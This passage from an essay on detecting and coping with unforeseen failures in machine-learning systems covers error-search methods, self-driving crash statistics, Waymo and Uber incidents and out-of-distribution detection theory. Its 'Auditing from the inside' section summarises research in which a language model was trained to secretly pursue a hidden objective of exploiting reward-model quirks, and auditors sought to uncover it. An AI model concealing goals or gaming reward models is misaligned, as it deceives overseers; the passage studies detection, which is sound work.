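Suppose 100 of 10,000 confident answers are wrong, all of them among the 200 answers about white dogs. A reviewer who labels 250 answers at random will find two or three errors. The reviewer could instead divide the answers into 50 groups of 200, with the white dogs as one group, and label four from each. Those 200 labels would turn up about two errors, both among the white dogs, and using the remaining 50 labels on that group would find about 25 more. If the 100 errors were spread evenly over all the groups, this search would do no better than random labelling, so the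 method depends on errors being clustered.

That is a reasonable assumption when errors come from a gap in the training data, but the grouping has to separate the affected cases from the others. If the features make a wheelchair user look like a litter bin, the program will put both in one large group of correctly rejected bins, and labelling a few examples from that group will probably miss the person. The collection also has to contain the new situation. Recordings from real use can include many of the situations missing from the training data and some rare events, but somebody has to search the recordings before the harm occurs.

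### Disturbing the input

Fault injection is an older method from safety engineering. Testers deliberately corrupt part of a system, for example by blurring a camera image or cutting off a sensor, and watch how the rest responds. Koopman and Wagner recommended it for self-driving cars because it can create conditions that might otherwise take years of driving to encounter.

Adding a slight disturbance to recorded video can also reveal weaknesses unrelated to a broken sensor. Edge Case Research, a company that Koopman co-founded, built a tool that does this and compares the detections before and after. The disturbance should not make a person in the video any harder to see, so if the detection disappears, the system was probably already close to missing that object. An engineer can then look for what such objects have in common. Ansys gives the example of a tow truck that the system identified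 correctly at first, but that further analysis showed it could have missed. Nobody has to label the video first, which matters when test vehicles record millions of miles.

Comparing what a system detects in clear and disturbed video is most useful for situations near the edge of what it has learned, such as a yellow vest that it detects in some frames but not in others. The comparison is much less useful for mistakes the system makes consistently. A detector that has learned to ignore anything shorter than a standing adult will miss a wheelchair user in both the clear video and the blurred one, so comparing them won't reveal the mistake. Testers also have to choose the disturbances, and they are likely to choose rain, fog and dirt on the lens because everybody already thinks of those.

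### Auditing from the inside

Since Adebayo and colleagues' experiments on images, researchers have developed tools that can sometimes reveal a rule nobody named in advance. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a concealed goal. The goal was to get high scores from the reward models used in training, including by exploiting their supposed quirks, such as rating recipes higher when they contain chocolate. Four teams that did not know the goal then searched the model for worrying behaviour.

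Three of the four teams found the goal. They had access to the model's internals and its training data, and used sparse autoencoders, searches of the data and unusual prompts. The fourth team could only chat with the model, and failed. Four teams are too few to estimate success rates, but the difference in access is striking. The training data also contained documents about the quirks, so a team that searched for the right words could read about them, whereas a coverage gap leaves no such documents to find.

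*AuditBench*, a larger test from 2026, contains 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours between them. Asking the models directly does not reveal these behaviours, so an AI agent investigated with various tools. The most effective tools used another model to write many different prompts. Some others produced useful evidence on their own but did not improve the agent's results. Even when a tool exposes a relevant clue, the investigator has to notice it and draw the right conclusion.

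In both studies, researchers had put a specific behaviour into the model, and the auditors knew there was something to look for. A pedestrian detector's failure to notice wheelchair users isn't a behaviour of this kind, and it may not correspond to any part of the network. An audit might still find the rule behind the failure, for example that the detector relies on adult height. From that rule, a reviewer can work out that the detector will miss wheelchair users, toddlers and people kneeling to tie a shoelace, which is much easier than imagining every kind of person who might be in a street.

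### People who keep looking

All of these searches end when the budget or the time before release runs out. Jones describes an organisation that tries to keep searching indefinitely. At the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which builds and maintains Britain's nuclear warheads, one group makes the safety case, a second, independent group challenges it and a third decides. Experience suggested that these groups might still miss a flaw, so a fourth group of scientists has the sole fixed task of probing the design and asking "what if".

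Jones thinks standard procedures are unlikely to uncover flaws that nobody has reason to suspect, and that capable people with the freedom to explore have a better chance. He concedes that a business might see such people as unproductive overhead. He gives no figures for how many flaws they have found, so the case for giving them that freedom depends on how bad a missed flaw would be.

The establishment also tries to reduce how much these people have to search. Its designers keep the warhead simple and limit what can affect its safety, because each additional influence could start another chain of events. Developers of self-driving cars can do some of this by restricting where a car operates, but a public street will always contain far more than they have listed.

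## Evidence from self-driving cars

One way to find out what can happen on a public street is to drive on it for long enough. The rarer failures have to be, the longer this takes, and for self-driving cars it takes discouragingly long.

### The arithmetic of test driving

Koopman and Wagner imagined a fleet of a million cars, each driven for an hour a day, with a target of no more than one catastrophic computer failure in the whole fleet every 1,000 days. That allows one failure in

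1,000,000 cars × 1 hour × 1,000 days = 1 billion hours.

If the target for self-driving cars is at most one failure per billion hours, a hundred test cars running day and night would take about 1,140 years to drive a billion hours. By the rule of three, they would have to drive three times as long without a failure to give 95 per cent confidence that they met the target. This target is far stricter than anything we ask of people. A fleet driving a million hours a day could fail once every 1,000 days and still meet it. At an average of 25 miles an hour, that fleet would cover 25 million miles a day, and human drivers covering the same distance would have a fatal accident about every four days at the usual American death rate.

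Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, chose the easier target of matching human drivers. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, so *p*, the chance of a death in any one mile, was 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. The rule of three then gives the distance *n* that the cars must drive without a death, for 95 per cent confidence that they are no worse than human drivers:

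*n* ≈ 3/*p* = 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving non-stop at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Cars that are safer than human drivers could still easily fail a test of covering that distance without a death. If their true death rate is half the human one, they have only a 22 per cent chance of passing.

Once deaths do occur, a developer has to estimate their rate. In *n* miles the expected number of deaths is *np*, and chance makes the actual number vary by about √(*np*). To be 95 per cent confident of an estimate within 20 per cent of the truth, the developer needs 1.96√(*np*) to be no more than 0.2*np*, which means about 96 deaths. At the human rate that takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the hundred cars. Less serious events are more common and need much less driving:

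| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without the event to match the human rate | Miles to estimate the rate within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot establish safety by test driving alone before they sell the cars. Their calculations are also optimistic, because they assume that the test roads resemble the roads where the cars will later drive, that failures happen independently, and that nobody changes the software in the meantime. Several of the incidents below occurred because one of these assumptions was false.

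### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any pedestrian crossing. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary, but she was looking at her phone.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the final seconds in its 2019 report. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, early enough to stop. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she was moving steadily into the car's path. It predicted a collision with 1.2 seconds left, but Uber's engineers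 had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, to avoid stopping for false alarms. They had also switched off the emergency braking system that Volvo had built into the car.

The NTSB found that the design made no allowance for people crossing the road away from a marked crossing. Even if the software had recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian, it would only have projected her observed movement forward, without assuming that she meant to cross. It is easy to foresee that people will cross in such places, so an ordinary design review should have caught the gap.

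The black swan problem may partly explain the Uber crash. People and bicycles are both familiar, but a person pushing a bicycle is less so, and the detector may never have learned about that combination. This cannot be confirmed because Uber has not published its training data. Software that tracked an unidentified object's movement and braked for it would probably have saved the pedestrian, even without recognizing what she was. The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause and also blamed Uber's poor safety management.

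Uber later changed the software to predict such crossings and removed the one-second delay. In a simulated replay of the crash, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact. A replay shows only that the new software handles a situation its engineers already know about. Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020, before the cars had driven enough to show whether the software could handle situations the engineers didn't know about.

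### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power failure darkened a large part of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis stopped in the streets and added to the traffic jams.

Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights. Its cars treat a junction with dead lights as an all-way stop, as the law requires of human drivers. Waymo says they got through more than 7,000 such junctions on the day of the blackout. But a car sometimes sent a request to a human assistant to confirm that it was safe to go, a precaution left over from the early days of the service. That day, so many cars sent requests at once that the assistants fell behind, and the cars waited.

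Suppose each of 800 cars needs help every two hours on average. That makes about seven requests a minute, which ten assistants can handle if each request takes a minute. If a blackout makes every car send a request every ten minutes instead, 80 arrive each minute and the queue grows by 70 a minute. A test would have to include many cars in the same blackout to reveal this problem, because testing one car at a thousand junctions that go dark on different days would never produce the queue.

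Waymo said it would give its cars information about power failures so that they could proceed with fewer confirmations. Only another large blackout, or a very good simulation of one, can show how well that works.

### School buses in Austin

American drivers have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and its stop sign out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's designers knew this, and the cars did slow or stop, but in autumn 2025 some then drove on while the sign was still out. Schools in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta another six, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. During one of these violations, a student was crossing the street.

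Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. The software had long included a feature that keeps the cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, a car waiting at a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way, and the older feature then made it move off.

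Every part of the street scene had been familiar for years, but the software release had created a new combination of an old feature and a changed one. All the miles Waymo's cars had driven before the release were therefore evidence about an earlier system without that combination.

Waymo sent a correction to all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall in December. In the United States, a software update that corrects a safety defect counts as a recall, even if no car goes back to a garage. Waymo had linked the fault to 12 traffic citations and no collisions. It believed the update made its cars better than human drivers in such situations, according to Axios in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the Austin school district told the regulator about five more incidents in November. Waymo tested its software on the district's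 own buses in December, but the district's count had still reached 24 by mid-January, according to Ekbatani (2026) in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

One of the January incidents had a different cause. The NTSB gives a preliminary account of it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Four human drivers had already passed the bus while the Waymo was stopped, and a fifth followed the Waymo.

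In this case, the software had stopped the car and requested help in a doubtful situation, as one would want. The assistant made the mistake, although every American driver learns about this situation. Investigators have not yet determined the cause, so it is unclear what the assistant could see.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the 2025 correction had worked. The Straits Times reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing it. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but schools are closed for much of the summer, and a car can break the law without being cited. The first correction did not fix the problem, though later ones may have.

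### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo on a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit came to flood water too deep to drive through. The software identified the water as a possible danger and slowed the car, but kept going.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, describes a fault in how 3,791 vehicles responded to flood water on faster roads. Floods are a well-known hazard, and the cars detected the water, so training the detector on more pictures of it would not have helped. A moderate slowdown makes sense for a puddle, but the cars did much the same for water that could make them lose control.

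On the same day, Waymo stopped its cars from driving at times and places where they were likely to meet a flooded high-speed road. This narrowed their operational design domain, the set of stated conditions (places, weather, speeds) in which an automated vehicle may drive itself. The restriction was an interim measure while the company developed a proper fix, and it seems not to have been enough. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* mentions that in May Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets. Keeping cars away from floods with maps and forecasts requires someone to predict where the floods will be.

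### Construction zones on freeways

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025, after years of mostly city driving. The company expected freeways to be difficult, and roadworks are among their most familiar hazards.

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and entered a construction zone. Five more did the same on 19 April. The company restricted freeway driving until it had given its cars better information about planned closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between traffic cones into active construction lanes. CBS News describes one of the spring incidents, in which a couple on their way to San Francisco watched their Waymo speed up past construction signs and flashing lights while police chased it.

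In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the May incidents to a failure to recognise the construction zone, to giving too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or to both. Failing to recognise a closed lane may reflect a gap in what the car's perception system has learned, whereas recognising the closure and entering it to avoid another hazard reflects the wrong priorities. Waymo stopped its freeway service in May, recalled 3,871 vehicles in June, and updated the software to address both faults and to slow the car down whenever it might be in a construction zone. According to the filing, the gradual return to freeways began on 25 June. Holt (2026) reported on it in late July in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

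Despite the June update, Waymo's cars had eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On 6 November, the company made a further change to keep its cars away from closed lanes, but three cars drove into coned-off lanes a few days later, according to the recall notice quoted by Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. The June update may still have reduced how often this happens. We cannot tell from the 13 incidents in spring and 11 in autumn, because the recall notices do not give the number of freeway miles driven in each period.

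California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned driverless Waymos from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended its freeway service in the rest of the country. On 19 November it filed a recall over closed freeway lanes, covering 4,488 vehicles. When Rivers wrote on 30 November, Waymo's only remedy so far was to keep the cars off freeways.

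Philip Koopman blames the way the cars learn. Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?* summarises an interview in which he said that Waymo has struggled with subtle details, such as a gap between two cones, since it moved to a system that learns driving from examples instead of following engineers' rules. Such a system can go wrong when something familiar appears in an unusual setting. His account fits the pattern of new combinations, but he is judging from outside, and only Waymo knows how many coned-off lanes its training data contain. Waymo's own explanation is also consistent with a fault in priorities.

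Speed makes all of these mistakes more dangerous. A car that can't handle a situation on a city street can usually stop and wait for advice, as the one in Austin did. Andrew Hawkins, transportation editor of The Verge, points out in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026) that this is much harder at 70 miles an hour. At that speed, a car covers about 31 metres a second, so it would travel more than 150 metres during a five-second wait for an answer.

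### Police officers and hand signals

The California ban also cited a different kind of incident, in which a Waymo tried to overtake Highway Patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* dates it to 6 November. The officers were conducting a traffic break, in which a patrol car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. This clears a stretch of road ahead, for example so that a crew can remove debris.

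In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, the journalist Hogan describes driving into a traffic break when he had never heard of one. Though confused, he slowed down and stayed behind, because a police officer swerving with lights on probably wants drivers to hold back. Like a system with no traffic breaks in its training data, Hogan had no experience of them, but he knew what police officers do and why they might block a road, so he responded correctly the first time. Waymo's June update had improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles, but only where the software detects that the car may be in a construction zone. A traffic break can happen on an ordinary stretch of road, which may be why the improvement did not help.

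A second recall, filed on 19 November, concerned junctions where an officer directs traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the recall came after a collision. A Waymo had been following an officer's directions when something briefly hid the officer from view. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped. The car apparently dropped the instruction once its sensors lost sight of the officer, much as Uber's software lost Herzberg's path whenever it reclassified her. Waymo had already completed the update for this fault on 6 November, and it is too early to know whether the update works.

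Not all of these incidents were black swans. Engineers had foreseen school buses, floods, roadworks and dark traffic lights, and had written features for at least some of them. The traffic break is the most likely to have been a situation the system had hardly encountered, though the Highway Patrol uses traffic breaks routinely. In most of the other cases, the surprise was in how the parts of a large system behaved together, or in how a car responded to something its sensors had detected correctly.

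### How often robotaxis crash

Waymo's cars appear to crash much less often than human drivers do. The company says they have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes, a figure Rivers repeats. This is a company's claim about its own product, but it is better supported than such claims usually are.

The largest peer-reviewed comparison is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). It compares Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver with the number that human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse, 92 per cent fewer that injured pedestrians and 82 per cent fewer that injured cyclists.

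The uncertainty is large for the worst crashes because they are so rare. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction in serious-injury crashes runs from 39 to 99 per cent. Human drivers would have caused about 0.6 deaths over this distance at the national rate that RAND used, so the study provides almost no evidence about deaths.

The researchers all worked for Waymo, though journal reviewers checked their methods. Outsiders can examine the crash counts because companies have to report robotaxi crashes to the federal government. But the mileage comes from Waymo, and the comparison depends on how one estimates the human crash rate, since people do not report every minor crash.

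Insurance claims are a partial check, because an insurer loses money if it misjudges the risk. In a 2024 paper in *Heliyon*, Di Lillo and colleagues from the insurer Swiss Re and from Waymo compared liability claims against Waymo's cars with those against human drivers. Over 3.8 million driverless miles, Waymo had no injury claims, where human drivers would have had about four, and 76 per cent fewer property damage claims than human drivers. If the cars had been as risky as human drivers, the chance of no injury claims would have been between 1 and 2 per cent.

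Fewer studies come from people with no connection to the company. In *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, the Los Angeles Times reports that its own analysis of federal data shows Waymo's crash rate per million miles falling. It also reports that the number of accidents involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled last year as the company put more cars on the road, which is compatible with a falling rate.

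In a 2024 paper in *Nature Communications*, Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding of the University of Central Florida compared crashes of automated and human-driven vehicles. They matched crashes under similar conditions and found that automated vehicles were generally less likely to crash. But their odds of crashing were 5.25 times as high as those of human-driven vehicles at dawn or dusk, and about twice as high when turning. The data covered several companies and were a few years old. The researchers had only crash reports, not the miles driven in each condition, so a fleet that drove a lot at dusk could look more dangerous at dusk than it was. The result is a reason to examine these conditions separately, but it is weak evidence about how dangerous they are.

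### Why a good average can hide bad failures

A crash rate is an average over all the miles a fleet drives, and nearly all of those miles are ordinary. The following figures are invented to show how the two kinds of evidence fit together.

| | Share of miles | Human crashes per million miles | Robotaxi crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary situations | 99.9% | 1 | 0.1 |
| Unusual situations | 0.1% | 2 | 100 |
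| All miles | 100% | 1.0 | 0.2 |

This robotaxi has 80 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers overall, although it is 50 times as dangerous in unusual situations. Real human drivers crash largely because they get drunk or tired, look at their phones or drive too fast, and a computer does none of this. A system can therefore save many lives just by avoiding these lapses, even if it handles a traffic break worse than a driver who has never seen one.

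The average also depends on where the cars drive. If unusual situations in the example rise from 0.1 to 1 per cent of miles, the robotaxi's rate goes up to 1.1 crashes per million miles, slightly worse than the human drivers' 1.01, without any change in the software. Kusano and colleagues compared driving on city streets, so their result does not transfer to freeways, where speeds are higher and the hazards differ.

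Many of the incidents in this section would not appear in a crash rate. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault or from the closed freeway lanes. A car that drives through a construction zone when no workers are in its path still adds safe miles to the record. If the same fault recurs often enough, someone will eventually be in the way, so regulators have good reason to act before the crash rate changes. California took a sensible approach to a fleet with a good average and a known weakness by banning the cars from freeways but letting them continue on ordinary streets, where Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week.

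Human mistakes are also mostly independent. When one driver misreads a row of cones, the next usually gets it right. Waymo's cars share their software, so a situation that causes an error in one is likely to cause it in others. Of the 24 closed-lane incidents in 2026, 15 happened on just three days. Koopman and Wagner's figure of a billion hours is based on the assumption that failures arrive one at a time, and a single fault that affects a million cars on the same morning could be much worse than one would expect from the average.

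Because self-driving cars share software, a company can correct all of them at once. Waymo installed its June update on its whole fleet in two weeks, faster than anyone could retrain every human driver. But the correction that reached every car was incomplete, and by October the cars were driving into closed lanes again.

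## Ways of acting safely when a situation is new

A software correction comes after the failure that prompted it. To limit the harm of a first encounter, a system has to act sensibly before anyone has shown it the right answer. The *q*/2 argument does not rule this out, because it concerns a learner that must answer yes or no to every case. A system that recognises an unfamiliar case can instead abstain, meaning that it declines to act or answer and either stops or asks for help.

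### Scores, thresholds and alarms

An out-of-distribution detector gives each input a score and raises an alarm if the score, compared with a threshold, suggests that the input is too unfamiliar. The simplest score is the classifier's own confidence. With a threshold of 70 per cent, a photograph that the classifier labels "dog" with 60 per cent confidence triggers the alarm. But networks can be very confident about inputs far from their training data, so other detectors measure how far an input's internal representation is from those of the training examples. A common measure, the Mahalanobis distance, allows for how much the training examples vary in each direction. A distance of two units from the average counts as large in a direction where the examples typically vary by half a unit, but small in one where they vary by ten.

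Suppose a million inputs include 100 novel ones. A detector catches 95 per cent of the novel inputs and raises a false alarm for 1 per cent of the familiar ones. It then raises 95 real alarms, misses five novel inputs, and raises 9,999 false alarms. Fewer than one in a hundred of these roughly 10,100 alarms is real. In general, if *r* is the share of inputs that are novel, *t* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

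share of alarms that are real = *rt* / (*rt* + (1 − *r*)*f*).

When novel inputs are rare, the share of alarms that are real depends mostly on the false-alarm rate, *f*. Catching all 100 novel inputs would raise this share only from 0.94 to 0.99 per cent. For half the alarms to be real, *f* would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,500.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms, but the detector then misses more novel inputs. If the scores of familiar and novel inputs follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that allows only 100 false alarms in the million would catch about 60 of the 100 novel inputs. The best threshold depends on what an alarm does. If it saves a picture for an engineer to look at later, 10,000 pictures out of a million are manageable. If it makes a car brake hard, 10,000 emergency stops would probably cause more crashes than they prevent.

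Real detectors often do much worse than this one. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested 14 image classifiers with several scores based on confidence. With each threshold set so that 95 per cent of familiar images passed without an alarm, the detectors missed on average more than 60 per cent of the novel images. At those rates, the million inputs would produce about 50,000 false alarms and fewer than 40 correct ones.

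### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues think a better formula for the score won't solve this. A confidence score measures how uncertain the classifier is about which of its labels to give, not whether the input comes from a new source. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a classifier trained on ImageNet is rightly uncertain about their labels even though the photographs are familiar. A classifier trained only on cars and trucks, however, may confidently label a dog "truck" if the dog shares the features that distinguish trucks from cars.

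Measuring distances inside the network has a related weakness, because training pushes a network to learn only the features that help with its task. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) calls deep learning systems "lazy" in this sense. Li and colleagues trained a network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which did not require it to tell dogs from cats, and then tested it on dogs. When they compared a random dog photograph with a random familiar one, the detector scored the dog as less familiar only 53.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

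The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich presents a similar experiment in a talk, *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (2025). A network learned six kinds of object, and training pushed their images away from the centre of its internal representation. Most images of four new kinds stayed near the centre, where a detector could identify them as new, but many others landed among the known kinds, where the detector could not distinguish them.

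Training on more varied data gives a network more features, and detection improves, but slowly. Li and colleagues tested how well, at best, the features of a very large network pretrained on images from across the internet could distinguish familiar images from novel ones. They trained a separate classifier on both kinds, and it still ranked more than 5 per cent of pairs of familiar and novel images the wrong way round. They call this error irreducible, which is a little too strong, since their classifier could only draw a straight boundary and a more flexible one might do better. But their classifier was trained on examples of the novel images, which a real detector does not have.

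Other remedies also depend on guessing what the novelty will look like. One is to add an "anything else" class. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, and gave it cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It then recognised bottles and cans as novel, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups. Another is to train the network to be unsure about a large collection of unrelated images. This improved the detection of novelty on most of their tests, but made the network over 10 per cent less accurate on altered versions of familiar objects, which it should still recognise.

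Modelling the training distribution and flagging whatever is improbable under it is not a reliable way to detect novel inputs. Whether a value should be flagged depends on how likely it is among novel inputs relative to familiar ones, and the training data contain only familiar ones. Suppose familiar measurements follow a bell curve centred on 0 and novel ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The values 2 and −2 are equally improbable for a familiar input, so this method flags both or neither. But a novel input is about 7 times as likely as a familiar one to produce a value near 2, and about 400 times less likely to produce one near −2.

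Li and colleagues show convincingly that these detectors do not measure novelty. For safety, though, a developer mainly wants to know whether the system is about to do something harmful. An alarm for a familiar but ambiguous photograph counts as a mistake in a novelty test, but it may be right if the system was going to guess. Failing to flag a new input because the system is confident is more serious, since the system then acts on a wrong answer that nobody checks.

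Developers also have trouble measuring how well their detector works. The National Academies point out that collecting novel inputs is paradoxical, because anyone who has them will usually want to train on them, and then they are no longer novel. A team can hold some back for testing, but the result is valid only if those inputs represent future novelties, which nobody can check before deployment.

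### When detection is provably learnable

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked when a detector trained only on familiar examples is guaranteed to get close to the best detector in its class as the examples increase, whatever the novel inputs turn out to be. They proved that no method can guarantee this in general if familiar and novel inputs may overlap. One reason is that an input that could be either should trigger an alarm only if novel inputs are common enough, and the training examples don't show how common they will be.

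Even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, there is often no guarantee that a detector can learn to tell them apart. Fang and colleagues found that, for detectors built from ordinary fully connected networks, this guarantee exists if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photographs meet that condition in principle, but a colour picture of only 32 by 32 pixels has about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible versions. The obvious method for a finite set is to flag everything that was not in the training data, which would require examples on that scale before the detector stopped flagging familiar inputs.

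The results are better for novel images that differ clearly from the familiar ones in both content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that developers need different detectors for different settings. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) show in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that several of the impossible cases become possible if the number of examples needed may depend on the particular problem. This relaxation is reasonable, but a developer who doesn't know which problem he faces can't tell when he has enough examples.

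### Learners that may decline to answer

In 2008 Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh proposed a standard called "knows what it knows", or KWIK. A learner receives inputs one at a time, in any order, and future inputs do not have to resemble past ones. For each input, the learner either answers or declines, and when it declines, it gets the correct answer. With high probability, all the answers it gives must be accurate, and the number of times it declines must stay below a fixed limit.

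If there are finitely many possible rules and no errors in the labels, a simple method meets this standard. The learner keeps every rule that fits the answers so far. It answers when all of these rules agree and otherwise declines. Each time it declines, the correct answer eliminates at least one rule, so with *N* rules it declines at most *N* − 1 times. In the pedestrian detector example, eight rules fit the five labelled objects. Under this method the detector would decline once each for the wheelchair user, the running child and the person walking away, and make no mistakes.

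The KWIK learner may have to decline to answer very often to avoid mistakes. Suppose exactly one of a million settings on a machine is dangerous, and nobody knows which. A learner that always answers "safe" makes one mistake, which may be fatal. The KWIK learner makes none, but it may decline 999,999 times, because any setting it hasn't checked could still be the dangerous one.

The method also assumes that the correct rule is among those the learner started with. If the designers left out every rule that classifies a seated person as a pedestrian, the surviving rules would all classify the wheelchair user as a non-pedestrian. The learner would then give the wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

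Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2020 how to use unlabelled examples from the new environment, even if an adversary has chosen them. Their learner first finds a rule that fits the labelled training examples. It then looks for another rule that also fits them but disagrees with the first on many of the new inputs. It declines to classify the inputs on which the two disagree, and repeats the search until it finds no more such rules. Unlabelled photographs of a new street could not show which of the labellings *f*₁ and *f*₂ was true, but the learner can use them to find inputs on which rules that fit the training data disagree.

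Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, with enough examples, this learner gives few wrong answers in the new environment and rarely declines inputs from the old one. They assume that one rule from a known, limited class is always correct in both environments. The learner can decline any number of inputs from the new environment, and may decline all of them if they are all unfamiliar. It also needs a batch of new inputs to compare, which a car does not have when it first reaches a frozen road.

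### Asking a mentor

An agent that acts in the world faces a harder problem than a classifier, because its mistakes can be irreversible. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a choice called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent has no way to tell beforehand which is which, and it can't learn by trying because a wrong choice can't be undone.

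In an earlier paper, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, gave the agent a mentor who shows, when asked, what he or she would do. Let *μ*ₜ be the chance that step *t* passes without a catastrophe, given that none has happened before. The chance of getting through all *T* steps is

*μ*₁ × *μ*₂ × … × *μ*_T.

Learning theory usually requires only that the average loss per step become small, which does not ensure survival. An agent with a 1 per cent risk at each of 10,000 steps has a low average risk, but its chance of surviving all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Plaut and colleagues therefore require that the gap between the agent's overall chance of survival and the mentor's shrink towards zero as the number of steps, *T*, grows. The share of steps on which the agent asks for help must also shrink towards zero.

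One approach assumes that a mentor's advice carries over between similar situations. If the agent is in situation *x* and copies what the mentor did in *x*′, its chance of avoiding a catastrophe changes by at most *L* times the distance between the two situations. With *L* = 0.5 and a distance of 0.02, copying adds at most one percentage point of risk.

This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor for help on a vanishing share of steps is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The agent succeeds if the mentor's policy also belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. It mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm and asks for help when a situation is far from those it knows.

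The 2025 paper extends the result to agents that pursue a reward as well as avoid disaster, and shows how many steps this can require. If *n* numbers describe a situation, the upper limit on the average shortfall per step shrinks in proportion to *T* to the power −1/(2*n* + 2), where *T* is the number of steps. Reducing the limit to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many steps with one number, and 10²² times as many with ten. The agent may do much better than this limit, but describing a street scene takes far more than ten numbers.

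The agent is about as safe as its mentor, but no safer. The approach also assumes that similar situations call for similar actions. Koopman's worker holding a stop sign looks much like a pedestrian leaning on one, yet the two call for different actions. Similarity need not be measured by appearance, but some description of the scenes must put these two far apart.

### Pessimism about unknown unknowns

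In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter describe an agent designed to be cautious. It keeps many models of the world and weights them by how well they have predicted events so far. It selects the highest-weighted models, adding them until their weights total a chosen level, such as 95 per cent. Then it takes the action with the best worst-case outcome across those models.

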